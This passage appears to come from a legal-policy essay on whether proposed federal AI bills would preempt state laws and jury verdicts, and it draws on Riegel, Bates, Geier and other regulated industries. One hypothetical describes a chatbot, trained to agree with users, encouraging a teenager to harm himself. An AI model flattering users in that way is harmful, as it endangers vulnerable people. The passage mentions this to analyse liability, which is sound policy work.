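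Fu and Phillips-Robins studied a wider range of technologies, including airlines and genetically modified food, and found that Congress rarely displaces state law without a federal replacement. Congress usually preempts state law to keep a national industry from fragmenting, to restrain a single state, or to use federal expertise. Major preemption laws have typically had bipartisan support, and few have covered an entire policy area.

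They think the best time to act is after conflicting state laws start to multiply but before states are deeply committed to them. Food labeling followed this pattern. When many states began considering their own labels in the late 1980s, manufacturers asked Congress for a national rule. Congress wrote strict requirements and let states enforce them but not change them. GAAIA would similarly let state attorneys general enforce its duties on frontier developers.

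Congress can also override a state law quickly. Vermont began requiring labels on genetically modified food in 2016, and within a month President Obama had signed a law replacing its rule with a much weaker national one. That weakens the case for preempting state AI laws before they cause trouble. But Vermont's law was narrow, and most experts thought such food posed no additional risk. Congress might find it harder to agree on a disputed AI safety rule.

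For AI, Fu and Phillips-Robins preferred gradual steps to blanket preemption. In 2025 they suggested that Congress begin with national security risks and perhaps transparency, then adjust the boundary over time. They called a division between development and deployment "one natural place to start". The frontier AI laws that states have passed since then are too similar to create the kind of conflict that led Congress to act on food labels.

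### Jury verdicts against AI developers

If a lab's chatbot encourages a teenager to harm himself, his parents might sue, arguing that the lab designed its model badly by rewarding it during training for agreeing with users. If they win, the lab will probably train its next model differently, so the lab may argue that the verdict is a state rule on model development.

*Riegel* gives the lab some support because the Court said that a state's "requirements" normally include its common-law duties, even those that apply to every kind of product. Under *Bates*, preemption depends on the subject of the duty, and a duty to design a reasonably safe model concerns development. But a general duty of care does not "specifically" regulate development, and GAAIA also preserves common-law remedies, so its preemption clause should not bar the parents' suit.

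After *Geier*, the lab could still argue that the verdict conflicts with federal policy. It would need to identify a federal choice that the verdict would upset, like the plan in *Geier* for a mix of restraints in cars. The lab would probably lose, because GAAIA contains no such choice about how chatbots treat teenagers and CAISI's standards are voluntary.

The outcome of a suit over a catastrophe would be harder to predict. The developer could argue that a jury should not contradict a CAISI-licensed verifier that had judged its safety plan adequate. But the verifier would be a private organization that had reviewed a plan, whereas the FDA had approved Medtronic's catheter itself. GAAIA also gives immunity to verifiers but not to developers, which suggests that its sponsors expected developers to remain liable.

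The risk would grow if the Commerce Department later issued detailed safety standards that deliberately let developers choose among methods. Congress could reduce the risk by stating that federal AI standards are minimums. It could also allow even suits that conflict with a federal standard, since the Court in *Geier* did not deny that Congress has this power.

GAAIA would stop a state legislature from forbidding the lab's training method but let a jury make the lab pay for using it. In *Riegel*, the Court thought it implausible that Congress would give a single jury more power than state officials. But in *Geier*, the Court gave a reason Congress might do so, which is that it may accept some inconsistency between states so that injured people can get compensation. The parents would need a remedy under state law, because GAAIA would not give them a federal one. But developers would not get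 fully uniform rules, since a jury in Texas could reject a design that a jury in Ohio had accepted.

The FRONTIER Act lacks GAAIA's exemption for common-law remedies, so whether it preempts a common-law claim would depend largely on the kind of claim. Under the reasoning in *Bates*, a claim that a developer built a dangerous model would fall outside the bill's three subject areas, because a duty to design a model safely is not a duty to disclose, undergo an audit or report an incident.

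A claim that the developer failed to warn the public about a catastrophic risk is more vulnerable to preemption because, like Durnell's claim, it would require a disclosure. The victims could argue that the bill's savings clause preserves their claim as one under a generally applicable law. Riegel lost on that argument, but he relied on an ambiguous FDA regulation, while the victims could rely on a clause in the statute itself.

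### Products with a fixed purpose

The FDA judges a medical device for the uses on its label. It once approved a heart pump for children with heart failure, even though fewer than half of those who used it survived. The agency could accept that risk because it knew which patients would receive the pump and what alternatives they had.

Nobody can review a general-purpose model this way. The same model might tutor a student, rank job applicants and talk to a suicidal teenager, and a mistake that hardly matters in one use could be fatal in another. A federal agency could test the model thoroughly and still not know whether it was safe enough for a use that a startup invented a year later. *Riegel* protects manufacturers because federal experts have already weighed a device's benefits against its risks, which no one would have done for most uses of a general-purpose model.

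The older laws also rely on a person who decides how to use the product. A state can discipline a doctor who misuses a catheter or fine a farmer who sprays in the wrong place, without changing the catheter or the pesticide. When a teenager talks to a chatbot, there is often no professional involved, and the model generates the words. The behavior a state wants to control therefore depends partly on training that GAAIA would bar the state from regulating. Driverless cars raise the same problem only for driving, while a general-purpose model raises it in every field where people use it.

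The comparison with nuclear reactors works better for dangers that don't depend on what customers want from a model. A reactor's radiation is equally harmful whoever buys the electricity, and a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous even if most people use it for homework. Federal experts could test for that ability once for the whole country. But federal regulators can refuse to license an unsafe reactor, whereas GAAIA would not require a developer to get a federal license before releasing a model.
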